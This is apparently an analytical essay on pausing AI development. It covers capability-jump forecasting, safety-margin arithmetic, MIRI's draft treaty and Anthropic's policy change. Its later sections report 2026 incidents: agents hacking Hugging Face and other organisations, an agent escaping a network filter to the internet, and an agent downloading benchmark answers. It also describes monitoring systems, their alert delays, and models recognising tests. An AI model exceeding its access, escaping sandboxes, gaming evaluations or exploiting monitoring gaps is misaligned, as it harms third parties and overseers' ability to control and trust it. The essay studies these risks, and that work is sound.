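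Some methods predict test scores more accurately. *Capability Salience Vector* (2025) weights tokens by how much they matter for a skill, instead of averaging the loss over all text. Its predictions during training had a mean squared error of 0.0001, or a typical error of about one percentage point.

Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, tested six forecasting methods on past results from 38 models. They predicted that by the start of 2026 the best agents would solve 87% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs, and that simpler set-ups would solve 54%. They thought these forecasts might be too low because they hadn't accounted for gains from more compute at inference. In November 2025, Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5, so the forecast for the best agents was probably about six points too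 high.

An error of six points would be small enough for many purposes, but these forecasts concern tests on which existing models already score above zero. A pause may depend on a skill for which every current model scores zero, in which case forecasters have no trend to extend. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), researchers can't yet tell whether new methods will make emergence easier to forecast, and they disagree about how unpredictable the jumps are.

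### New methods applied to existing models

A model can also gain an ability after its main training is over. The International AI Safety Report gives the example of adding large numbers, where performance jumped once users prompted models to work step by step.

Prompting and training methods that help large models may not help small ones. Wei and colleagues reported that step-by-step prompting beat ordinary prompting only in models trained with about 10²³ FLOP or more. Further training on written instructions made models trained with 7×10²¹ FLOP worse but improved those trained with 10²³. A developer who tried these methods only on small models would have concluded that they were useless. These thresholds aren't fixed, since other researchers soon got smaller models of a different design to follow instructions.

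A limit on training doesn't cover these gains or those from extra compute at inference. A safety test also goes out of date when somebody finds a better way to use the tested model. Evaluators would have to retest old models after each important new method, and a model that fails can't be recalled if its parameters are public.

### Precursors inside models

If a change inside the model always comes before a jump in behaviour, developers could watch for that change. Most of this research concerns the simple skill of continuing a sequence that appeared earlier in the text. Models do this with attention heads, components that select which earlier tokens to use.

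In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open models with saved copies, or checkpoints, from throughout training. They compared five model sizes, each trained with ten random seeds. The point at which a model learned to repeat a sequence was unpredictable, though larger models learned earlier on average. The probability of the right answer jumped between one checkpoint and the next. For most of training, checkpoints were 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, so the jump took less than 1% of the run, which would be about a day in a five-month frontier run.

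Baherwani and colleagues then copied the attention patterns of 16 heads from the checkpoint after a leap into the one before it. This recovered most of the gain, so the earlier model already had nearly everything the skill required except the right attention patterns. The method can't forecast the leap, however, because it uses patterns from a model that has already made it.

In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models that differed only in their random seeds and watched for an attention head that attends to the previous token, which models need before they can copy sequences. This head appeared a median of 975 steps before the copying skill, or about 15% of the training run. An alarm based on loss ranked the models equally well but gave only 50 steps of warning. Howe used half the models to set a 300-step forecast window, and the skill appeared within it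 in all 15 others. The same rule, fixed in advance, also worked on all 10 models of a new design and 9 of 10 trained on a new artificial language.

He also looked for cases where the rule would fail. He built a language in which attending to the previous token was useful in itself, and trained ten models that could not learn to copy. The rule gave a false alarm for all ten. Requiring an early change in behaviour as well as the attention head removed these false alarms. Halving the learning rate, which controls how much each step changes the model, more than doubled the warning time in steps, so a fixed 975-step rule would fail on many other set-ups. A proportional rule worked better, with the precursor appearing about 84% of the way to the skill.

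If that proportion held for a frontier model, there would be a little over three weeks' warning of a skill that emerged at the end of a five-month run, and about five days' warning of one that emerged after a month. A company could stop its own training run in that time, but governments probably could not stop all the others.

There is good reason to doubt that it would hold. This is a preprint by a single author, its main experiments used two-layer models, and the alarm depends on knowing which component the skill needs. Nobody knows which component a model would need to plan a cyberattack. Howe also tested an alarm that didn't require this knowledge, but it failed on new runs after promising early results. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that nobody has yet demonstrated a complete system for monitoring and intervening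 in training at scale.

### How the largest jump sets the margin

Without a reliable precursor of abrupt gains, developers have to test at intervals and leave a safety margin. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes margins measured in months or in compute adjusted for better algorithms. The right margin depends on how far capability can rise between a test and the point when development stops.

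A model that scores just below the trigger passes its test, and nobody looks again until the next one. By then capability has grown at its usual rate, it may also have jumped, and stopping takes further time. To stay below the danger level throughout, the trigger must satisfy

trigger = danger level / (*J* × 2^((*t* + *s*)/*d*))

where *J* is the largest plausible jump over that whole period, *t* the time between tests, *s* the time needed to stop and *d* the doubling time. Take the invented scale from the start, on which capability is 1 today, doubles every four months and becomes dangerous at 16, and suppose again that stopping takes two months.

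| Largest jump | Trigger if tests are four months apart | Trigger if tests are one month apart |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.7 | 9.5 |
| Twofold | 2.8 | 4.8 |
| Fourfold | 1.4 | 2.4 |
| Eightfold | 0.7 | 1.2 |

With an eightfold jump and four months between tests, the trigger is below today's level, so the pause should already have begun. Monthly testing raises the trigger to only slightly above today's level. More frequent tests reduce the amount of ordinary growth that goes undetected, but a jump that takes a day can happen undetected between monthly tests as easily as between yearly ones. A precursor that gave more than two months' warning would let regulators leave *J* out of the formula.

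The margin also has to be measured in suitable units, such as halvings of the per-step error rate. Suppose that 36% success on the 20-step task is dangerous. A trigger at 12% is only one halving away, although it looks cautious. A trigger at 1% is two halvings away, but evaluators would need several hundred attempts to measure such a low rate with any confidence.

Another option is to base the trigger on the speed of progress. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) proposes one that fires when a company's models improve at five times a baseline rate, measured over at least three months. If the baseline is 15 points a year on the Epoch Capabilities Index, the trigger requires a gain of almost 19 points in three months. As a rule of thumb, five points equal one doubling of the time horizon, so AI could by then complete tasks about 13 times as long. The trigger would detect a lasting acceleration,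 but only after a very large gain, so it can't replace a margin.

Choosing *J* is the hard part. Past jumps set a minimum for it but no maximum. The right value also depends on what the trigger measures. Broad averages such as loss have moved smoothly, which would justify a small *J*, but they are a poor guide to any particular danger. A test of one dangerous skill is much more closely tied to the harm, but it may need a larger *J* because researchers have found the jumps in single skills.

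## Arguments from unpredictability: stopping because the danger level is unknown

Setting a safety margin requires an estimate of the largest plausible jump in capability, and some people doubt that anyone can make one. If the jump has no known upper limit, no trigger for restrictions above today's capability level is safe, so restrictions have to start at once. *Stop AI Now*, a post on the computer scientist David Krueger's blog The Real AI, compares AI development to a runaway train heading for a cliff that nobody can see. Yudkowsky and PauseAI had already argued that nobody knows which level of capability would be catastrophic and that there would be no second attempt. The argument from unpredictability adds two premises: developers may get no warning as they approach that level, and stopping takes time. If all four premises hold, restrictions must start below the lowest level that could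 plausibly be dangerous.

*Stop AI Now* gives two reasons to expect little warning. First, researchers might find a learning algorithm far better than today's, or AI agents might start gathering energy and other physical resources and use them to speed up AI research. Second, the danger might come from an ability that nobody tests for. Stopping would probably take a long time, because the US government would have to decide to stop, reach an agreement with China and then bring in everyone else.

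The experiments on abrupt gains support the premise that individual skills can appear with little warning. Average scores across many tasks have changed more smoothly, but that doesn't help anyone who doesn't know which score is dangerous.

### Fog and stopping distance

Häggström, a mathematical statistician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, makes the same argument with the image of a car in fog near the Grand Canyon. He has used the image for some time, including in the title of an April 2026 talk he posted on his blog, "The fog is thick, the precipice may be near, and we are ill-prepared" (Häggström, in *The fog is thick*). When Amodei announced Anthropic's 14-day wait, Häggström wrote that he had been too generous in describing Amodei's plan as slowing from 90 km/h to 50, and that 85 would have been closer.

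In a 2025 essay for TIME, Yoshua Bengio had already compared AI development to driving through fog. OODA Loop's *A Potential Path to Safer AI Development* includes the essay's opening. His driver is on an unfamiliar mountain road without guardrails and may go over the edge by taking a curve too fast. Slowing down makes Bengio's driver safer, whereas in Häggström's version the car is safe only if it is stationary.

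Whether a driver should slow down or stop depends on how far the driver can see. On a dry road, a car needs roughly 65 metres to stop from 90 km/h and 25 metres from 50 km/h. Someone who can see 40 metres ahead should slow down but doesn't have to stop. Häggström's driver can hardly see a hand held in front of the face, so no speed is safe.

For AI, the stopping distance is the progress developers make between the first sign of danger and the moment when all of them have stopped. Suppose an international stop takes a year to arrange and capability doubles every four months. Tests would then have to detect the danger while capability was still three doublings, or a factor of eight, below the dangerous level. If pacing stretched the doubling time to eight months, detecting it at a factor of almost three would be enough. Pacing would therefore allow developers to stop in time if tests could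 detect danger at a factor of four or five. If tests could detect it only once capability had reached the dangerous level, pacing would only delay the harm.

Häggström and Amodei disagree mainly about what tests can show. Häggström is probably right about dangers that nobody has thought of, but hacking is easier to test for, and developers can predict that danger at least some way in advance.

The car analogy also leaves out competing developers. Häggström wants companies to stop and raise awareness of the risk, whatever their rivals do. Scher and colleagues estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. They think a US-China agreement that nobody enforced in other countries would last perhaps a couple of years before another developer caught up.

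### The premise that superintelligence would kill everyone

These arguments assume that AI becomes catastrophically dangerous past some level of capability. The best-known case for that assumption is *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a September 2025 book by Yudkowsky and MIRI president Nate Soares. They argue that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods and understanding anything like today's, humanity will go extinct.

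Scher and colleagues start from the book's claim and briefly explain why they find it plausible. They argue that nobody knows how to give a model a particular goal by changing its internal numbers, of which there may be trillions. Developers also keep failing at much easier tasks, such as preventing users from tricking models into giving forbidden answers. A superintelligence whose goals did not include human survival might kill people to stop them from building a competitor, or as a side effect of pursuing something else.

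*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, an early version of MIRI's draft agreement on the book's website, would ban activities that materially advance toward superintelligence "due to the uncertainty as to when further progress would produce ASI" (artificial superintelligence). MIRI kept this wording in the first article of the November 2025 version. The website's notes on the treaty advise against starting with smaller steps, because the situation may not become much clearer before it is too late.

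Elsewhere on the site, *But you're advocating control of how many advanced AI computer chips individuals can own* defends a limit of eight unmonitored H100s, Nvidia chips widely used for AI. If the limit is too low, a few people can't pursue interesting projects that would have required at least $270,000 of chips, whereas if it is too high, "everyone dies". Because the second harm is so much worse, the article favors the lower limit even if a higher one is very probably safe.

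### The terms of MIRI's draft agreement

Scher and colleagues propose a coalition that the United States and China would lead and other countries would join. A technical body would supervise AI training, chips and research, and either leading country could veto its decisions.

MIRI's example international AI agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they write that nobody can confidently predict a new AI's abilities before training it, so they limit compute instead. They also don't know how much compute is dangerous, which MIRI's *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* describes as "fundamental uncertainty". Because too high a limit could be fatal, they chose one below the point at which they expect danger with current algorithms.

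Many models already exceed that limit. Scher and colleagues put the number at 50 to 100 in mid-2025, and MIRI's *Summary* of May 2026 cites an estimate that about 30 had used more than ten times the compute the limit allows. These models could stay in use, but the agreement would ban further training of them that took more than 10²³ FLOP. Nobody can withdraw a model once its parameters are public, but governments can stop people from making large modifications to it.

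Developers training a model with between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would have to submit their code and data and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Models trained with 10²² FLOP have so far seemed harmless, and monitoring would show whether better algorithms were changing that. Developers could use only techniques on an approved list, and an unfamiliar technique would suggest that somebody had been doing forbidden research.

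Anyone with chips equivalent to more than 16 H100s would have to keep them in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. They would take a week to perform 10²² FLOP and two years to perform 10²⁴, so a small hidden cluster could pass the monitoring threshold but would struggle to reach the banned level. Scher and colleagues think data centres with 10,000 chips are probably easy to locate, while those with fewer than 100 may be quite difficult to find.

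### Why the agreement restricts research

Scher and colleagues admit that banning research is normally a bad idea. Their first reason for proposing a ban is that AI training is becoming more efficient. If training becomes three times as efficient every year, a limit of 16 chips would have to fall to five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would then have to monitor people's home computers, which might not be possible.

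Their second reason is that a single invention can reduce the compute needed for training faster than the trend. They cite an estimate that the transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.2, about two years of average progress. After another such invention, 16 hidden chips could match one of today's 10²⁴ FLOP runs in a little over three months instead of two years. Scher and colleagues worry especially about such inventions because they might give very little warning that the agreement was becoming unstable, whereas steady threefold progress would give plenty.

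Finally, someone might find a different approach to AI that needs far less compute than current methods. The ban would therefore cover more than machine learning. It would also cover methods of training across scattered chips and the design of more efficient AI chips. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, would continue.

These reasons draw on all three kinds of forecast. Scher and colleagues argue that governments shouldn't wait and pause later, because the field "lacks reliable methods to predict" when AI systems will develop dangerous capabilities. But they also rely on the efficiency trend, and they want the halt to begin before AI can automate AI research, which they think could set off a feedback loop. They cite median forecasts that AI will reach that ability between 2028 and 2033.

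| Term | What it relies on |
|---|---|
| Ban on training above 10²⁴ FLOP | Unpredictability of the danger level, plus a buffer for the efficiency trend |
| Ban on further training above 10²³ FLOP | The ban on new training, and what governments can enforce |
| Monitoring from 10²² FLOP | The harmless record of small models, and the efficiency trend |
| Monitoring of clusters above 16 H100s | The ban on training, and what inspectors can find |
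| Restrictions on research | The efficiency trend, and inventions that nobody can predict |
| Starting before AI automates AI research | A mechanism of sudden gain |

A proposal can consistently rely on efficiency trends while treating the danger level as unknown, because researchers can measure efficiency but not how close AI development is to catastrophe. The limit is so low because the danger level is unknown. Limiting compute isn't enough because of the efficiency trend, and the mechanism explains the urgency.

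Their claim that reliable prediction methods don't exist now is also weaker than a claim that AI abilities can never be reliably predicted, because it leaves room for better methods. It is more convincing about abilities that no model has yet shown than about scores on existing tests.

The part of the agreement that relies on the mechanism already needs updating. Scher and colleagues wrote in 2025 that existing models did not obviously seem capable of substantially advancing superintelligence just by running, so monitors could focus on training. METR has since found that AI is speeding up progress at Anthropic. The agreement would enforce its research ban partly by interviewing the thousands or tens of thousands of people with the necessary skills. If AI systems can do the research, these interviews will miss some of it. Scher and colleagues accept that governments would then have to control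 inference too, which would be more invasive, and they don't know how difficult that would be.

### Risks of ruin

In their 2014 paper *The Precautionary Principle*, Nassim Taleb, Rupert Read, Raphael Douady, Joseph Norman and Yaneer Bar-Yam set out a rule that suits this argument. Under this rule, if people suspect that an action could cause severe harm to the public everywhere, nobody should take it without near-certain scientific evidence that it is safe, and those who want to act must provide that evidence.

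Taleb and his co-authors apply this rule only to risks of ruin, meaning harm from which a whole system can't recover. They include genetically modified crops, which could spread worldwide, but not nuclear power, because they consider the harm from accidents comparatively limited and well understood. For risks of ruin, they reject the usual weighing of harm against benefits, since no finite benefit can compensate for ruin.

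They also stress that small risks of ruin add up if people keep taking them. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, makes the same point about AI. He discusses Scott Aaronson's "Faust parameter", the highest probability of extinction a person would accept in return for the benefits of advanced AI, which Aaronson puts at 2% for himself. Häggström warns against applying the parameter to each model separately. If every new model had a 2% chance of killing everyone, extinction would be more likely than not by the 35th model, or by the 693rd if the chance were 0.1%.

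This arithmetic assumes that each model brings a fresh, independent risk. If the danger instead lies at a fixed level of capability, the tenth model of the same strength adds little risk to the first. The total can't exceed the probability that the danger level lies somewhere in the range that developers pass through, however many models they build on the way. Ruin is therefore a better argument against raising capability than against using what already exists, which fits MIRI's decision to leave existing models running. (People can still find new and dangerous uses for an old model, so its risk isn't zero.)

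### Dangers on the other side

Someone who can't predict what more capable AI will do can't easily predict the effects of a worldwide halt either. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein raised this problem for precautionary principles in general. He argued that a strict rule against uncertain dangers forbids both acting and not acting, because both carry risks.

Scher and colleagues acknowledge that their agreement would give up useful AI capabilities, create some opportunities for authoritarian abuse, end America's lead in AI and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. It would also harm industry and financial markets. MIRI explains that members of the agreement could, as a last resort, use targeted cyberattacks and military force against facilities developing superintelligence. If such a facility belonged to a country with nuclear weapons, enforcement might itself cause a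 catastrophe.

The usual reply is that a government can lift a needless pause the next year, but nobody can reverse an extinction caused by continuing. Economists call the benefit of keeping a choice open "option value", and it can justify waiting even when the expected benefits of going ahead are positive.

The option-value argument for a halt assumes that people will learn something while they wait and that waiting causes no irreversible losses of its own. But a halt could delay AI-designed drugs, and people those drugs would have saved may die in the meantime. Advanced AI might also prevent other disasters, which is why Aaronson accepts a 2% risk from it.

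Suppose, with invented numbers, that a 30-year halt would reduce the chance of extinction from AI from 10% to 5%. If the world also faces a 0.1% chance each year of an extinction that advanced AI would have prevented, the halt adds about 3% to the risk over the 30 years and is still worthwhile. If that yearly chance is 0.3%, the halt adds more than 8% and does more harm than good. Because extinction could happen with or without a halt, its irreversibility doesn't settle the matter, and someone still has to estimate which risk is larger.

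Scher and colleagues make one such comparison in their answer on authoritarianism. They argue that if a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control it, which would threaten freedom more than data centre inspections would. This answer is reasonable, but it depends on a forecast about who would build superintelligence and how much power it would give them.

### How low is low enough?

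A rule that demands near-certain safety seems to forbid too much. Taleb and his co-authors anticipated the objection that nobody could cross the road by their standard. They replied that people look before they cross, and that one person's accident doesn't threaten the whole species. This answers the objection about roads, but their own example of genetically modified crops is harder to defend. A 2016 review by the US National Academies of Sciences found no substantiated evidence that foods from these crops were less safe than other foods. Because rare or slow ecological harm could still occur, the rule could hold back a useful technology for decades, even if the technology continued to look safe.

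Applied consistently to AI, this argument might require withdrawing existing models. *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, a forum post, mentions that some people at the AI company Conjecture argued for rolling back GPT-4 because nobody knew what it could do with better supporting software. If nobody knows where danger begins, it is hard to show they were wrong. MIRI doesn't go that far. It would let people train small models freely because such models have done no great harm, which is sensible but is a forecast based on past experience.

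The argument also needs some lower limit on the probability of catastrophe, because otherwise any frightening story could justify stopping any technology. Häggström recognises this problem. A one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people gives an expected 8,000 deaths, which he thinks deserves very serious weight. But he won't call such a risk forbidden on that basis alone, because the calculation resembles Pascal's wager, in which a tiny probability of an enormous outcome outweighs everything else. At a probability of 10⁻³⁰, he wouldn't worry at all. He avoids the problem with AI because he thinks its risk is a double-digit percentage, but that estimate can't be derived from the danger level being unknown.

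Not knowing the danger level is also not enough to set the numbers in the agreement, which Scher and colleagues call guesses. The book calls eight chips clearly safe, and the treaty on its website allows 16, with a note that this is "likely still safe for some time yet". Both numbers depend on someone's judgment about which levels are unlikely to be dangerous.

About 30 models had passed 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025 without a catastrophe, so the main limit of 10²⁴ leaves a buffer of at least tenfold if algorithms don't improve. One invention that raised efficiency as much as the transformer did would reduce the buffer to 1.4-fold, which average progress would use up in under four months, and a second would remove it. The real buffer may be far larger, because danger may begin well above 10²⁵. But anyone who argues that the danger level is unknown can't rely on that, so the research ban has to provide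 much of the protection.

An unknown danger level also gives no basis for deciding when to stop being cautious, because safe years below the limit provide no evidence about the levels above it. Scher and colleagues therefore tie the end of the halt mainly to progress in alignment research, which could succeed even if the danger level remained unknown.

### Certain of the outcome, uncertain of the date

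MIRI writes that if anyone builds a superhuman AI with present methods, "the most likely outcome is catastrophe". In its draft agreement, MIRI goes further and refers to the deaths of all people. Such confidence about what a much stronger model would do may seem odd from people who think nobody can predict what the next one will do.

The standard reply is that an outcome can be easier to predict than its timing or the path to it. Geologists are sure that the San Andreas Fault will cause another large earthquake, but they can't name the year. *Stop AI Now* uses the example of playing chess against a much better player, where you know that you will lose but not which moves will beat you.

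This reply shows that the two claims are consistent, but not that the confident one is true. People can predict the result of the chess game because stronger players have beaten weaker ones in millions of games, and geologists have records of past earthquakes, but nobody has a similar record for superintelligences.

The chess analogy also depends on the opponent wanting to win. The draft agreement defines superintelligence as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity, so a superintelligence could do this by definition, but whether it would remains open.

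Häggström answers with two classical ideas from work by Yudkowsky, Nick Bostrom and others. High intelligence is compatible with almost any ultimate goal, and almost any ultimate goal gives an AI reasons to preserve itself and acquire resources. If so, one can predict conflict with people without predicting the goal. This is the best reply available, because it explains how ignorance about an AI's goals could support a prediction instead of undermining it. Its weak point is that developers don't pick goals at random but train models to behave well, so the prediction requires that this training fail in a way that matters. Häggström cites experiments and real cases in which models misbehaved despite such training. These make failure plausible, but they involved systems much weaker than those the prediction is about, so they can't justify near-certainty.

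A case for halting doesn't need near-certainty of catastrophe, however. Scher and colleagues also argue that even a 10% chance of extinction would be unacceptable, given that the nuclear industry and others take strict precautions against far smaller and less likely disasters. Many more people could accept this premise, and it is easier to reconcile with ignorance about how AI will behave. But it makes the downsides of a halt matter much more, because if the chance of catastrophe is 10%, there is a 90% chance that a halt lasting decades would delay the benefits of AI without preventing an extinction.

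## Evaluations and incidents: pauses triggered by what is observed

Developers who don't know which level of capability is dangerous can still test each new model and stop if the tests show danger. This conditional pause doesn't require a forecast of when dangerous AI will arrive. AI companies have built safety policies around this idea since 2023, and in 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their training.

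### Thresholds, tests and safeguards

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. As GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains, the policy defined capability levels and the safeguards each one required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. That autumn, OpenAI announced that it was developing a similar policy, though it described the empirical understanding of catastrophic risk as "nascent". Such policies later became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU.

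A policy that ties pauses to test results combines a threshold, a test interval and a required safeguard. The threshold might be the ability to help an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguard might be security strong enough to stop thieves from copying the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy required the company to test its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) and at least every three months.

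Suppose, with invented numbers, that tests are three months apart and the safeguard takes nine months to build. If a model passes the warning level just after a test, the company won't notice for three months, so the safeguard will be ready a year after the model passed that level. If the dangerous level is a year of progress above the warning level, the company never has to stop. If it is six months above, the company has to pause for about six months. The pause ends when the safeguard is ready, so its length depends on how long the safety work takes.

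Basing a pause on what is observed addresses the problem of choosing a trigger and a length, but it relies on other forecasts: that the tests will detect the danger and that capability won't rise too far between tests. The company also has to be willing to stop when its rivals don't.

### Why Anthropic dropped its pledge

Anthropic's original policy required it to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety work fell behind, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. One executive explained that it didn't make sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

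The new version relies more on disclosure. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) provides for a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and outside review, and an appendix covers commitments related to competitors. Anthropic (2026) said in its announcement that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent.

Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and argued for the change, denied that the old policy had ever bound the company. Karnofsky (2026), *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that its text had warned that the company might drop key commitments if other developers didn't make similar ones. Critics had read the pledge differently. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* quoted an earlier description of such commitments, in which developers would delay "if needed"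 to get safeguards ready, and thought it would be strange if this had an unstated exception for cases where other groups weren't delaying. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that Anthropic had abandoned a commitment not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous.

Karnofsky is right about the text, but this makes the original pledge less useful as a safety measure. If a company may drop its pledge when rivals don't follow, outsiders who want to know whether it will stop have to predict what its rivals will do and how the company will next revise its policy. Anthropic lists three further versions of its policy between 2 April and 26 May 2026.

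Anthropic's reason is serious because a careful company that stops alone may lose its influence while others build the same dangerous model. Well before the change, Karnofsky tentatively judged in *We're not ready* that a pause would be bad if it relied on executive orders that the next government would probably overturn and did nothing about chips or algorithms. But Anthropic's argument about rivals applies equally before and after a model fails a safety test, so a company that fully accepted it would never pause alone.

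### Four pauses in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The incident made developers more willing to pause. OpenAI paused some of its development over safety concerns for the first time, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called for tools to coordinate the pace of development across companies and countries. By the end of November, OpenAI and Anthropic had each announced two pauses or delays.

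| Pause | Trigger | What stopped | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, announced 18 August | Hugging Face incident, and signs that Astra had critical hacking ability | Reinforcement learning on models meant for release | Two weeks, longer for the largest run |
| Anthropic, July–August | Break-ins during its own evaluations | External hacking evaluations and riskier training environments | Several weeks |
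| OpenAI, September | An agent in training reached the internet | Training, evaluation and tool use for the most capable models | 11 days |
| Anthropic, announced 30 November | No incident | Initial training of its next model | At least six weeks |

**OpenAI in August.** *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes OpenAI's two-week summer pause to the Hugging Face incident and to preliminary evidence that Astra might reach the "Critical" level for hacking in the company's Preparedness Framework. During the pause, OpenAI strengthened its research environments and extended its monitoring. Other research continued, and some work that had stopped right after the incident resumed under new controls.

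OpenAI held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run for longer, to wait for more evidence of alignment from smaller runs. It restarted the run on 28 August, according to its September post *Path to Astra*. It had not said in August how much evidence would be enough, so outsiders couldn't tell whether OpenAI had met its condition or relaxed it.

The new monitoring system also works as a conditional pause for individual runs. Detectors check a model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators. The monitoring uses about 20% as much compute as the inference it covers. OpenAI aims to alert its staff within 30 minutes. If a critical security boundary seems to have been crossed and staff can't confirm within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. Stopping when in doubt is the right default,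 but an agent may still have about an hour before anyone stops it, which could be long enough to break into another system.

On 30 July, Anthropic announced that it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs and discovered that Claude had hacked three organisations (KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*). In its 31 August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic reported that it had halted external hacking evaluations and paused its higher-risk reinforcement learning environments for several weeks.

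OpenAI's second pause was broader than its first. On 20 September, an agent that was supposed to search a stored copy of the web found a gap in the network filter and reached the live internet. OpenAI stopped that training run, then paused all other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. The paused work would resume once OpenAI had confirmed that the gap was closed and done more red-teaming, in which testers try to defeat the safeguards (IANS, *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*). OpenAI decided never to resume training the model involved. It announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on government websites over the summer (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

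OpenAI resumed training on 1 October, ending this pause after 11 days, according to ANI's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had set teams of agents to escape from their restricted environments, and they found previously unknown flaws that let them move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these flaws and then reported finding no easy way for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them. This does not rule out harder ways, which more capable agents might manage.

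OpenAI had said in advance what condition would end its pause, which most pause proposals don't do, but it also judged for itself whether it had met that condition. It announced the restart on 23 October, three weeks after it happened. The day before the announcement, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research had reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had patched those affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

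Anthropic delayed the start of pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, from November to January. It attributed the delay to a higher safety standard, and The Straits Times reported that the company would extend the delay if it was not satisfied with its progress by January. Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe that AI couldn't be built safely, but he named no test that would lead it to that conclusion.

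Anthropic is using the time to move more than 100 additional employees to safety projects and to set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. Before adopting major algorithmic advances, it is also assessing whether they make models harder to monitor (Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*). It had already fixed more than 18,000 security issues, which shows the work was needed, but nobody can tell whether six weeks is enough without knowing how many issues remain.

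Amodei called the six-week delay substantial because American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. If capability doubles every four months, the delay is about a third of one doubling time.

Only OpenAI's August pause involved a capability threshold that a company had written down beforehand. The others followed incidents or a decision to raise standards. These pauses show that companies will sometimes stop even if their competitors don't, which makes Anthropic's reasoning in February look too pessimistic. But they lasted weeks, and it is much easier for a company to stop for a few weeks than for the years that some alignment research may take.

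### What the tests missed

Shortly before it announced the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI had found gaps in its tests in another case. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained to work on tasks for a long time. The model failed in new ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, so the company paused access and used the failures to design new tests. A policy that relied only on the original tests would not have triggered this pause.

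Rare failures are easy to miss. If each of the three break-ins Anthropic found happened in a single run, the rate was one in 47,000. A developer who examined 1,000 runs would have had about a 2% chance of seeing any. The rate was probably higher among runs in which the model could reach the internet, but a developer who believes a test is sealed off won't count those runs separately.

Testing can also cause the harm it is supposed to prevent. KTVU's list of the year's incidents includes break-ins by Google's Gemini during a test of its hacking ability and by Meta's Muse during a test that a contractor had set up wrongly. A conditional pause assumes that developers can safely find out whether a model is dangerous. Testing for hacking ability requires an environment the model can't escape, and developers have to secure it before they know how much protection the model requires.

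Models may also recognise when they are being tested. In September, OpenAI's agent guessed that its task came from a public benchmark, downloaded the benchmark's questions and evaluation script from the stored web pages, and searched the questions for an answer. That agent was trying to score well, but a model that can recognise a test could also behave better during it than afterwards. Pachocki expects this awareness to increase in the next generation of models. If he is right, a clean test result will become weaker evidence of safety as models become more dangerous.

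Capability can also jump between one tested model and the next. Pachocki says OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematics problems for more than a year when it upgraded to a new model, which began to produce groundbreaking results one after another. This jump occurred in a harmless field and on a test that OpenAI was already running, but a similar jump in an untested skill could go unnoticed.

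### Perplexity and shared limits

In OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published on 22 November 2026, Pachocki proposes that developers track and compare models by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. He wants a measure that is simpler than individual skills and changes more predictably.

A language model gives a probability to every token that might come next. Its error on each token is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Log-perplexity is the average of these errors, which is the loss developers already track, and perplexity is *e* raised to that average. For example, a model that gives two successive correct tokens probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8 has a perplexity of 4, as if it had been choosing each time among four equally likely tokens. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1.

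OpenAI measured its models on its own internal code. The perplexities below assume natural logarithms.

| Model | Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What Pachocki associates with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model | 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| Expected next | 0.68–0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown |

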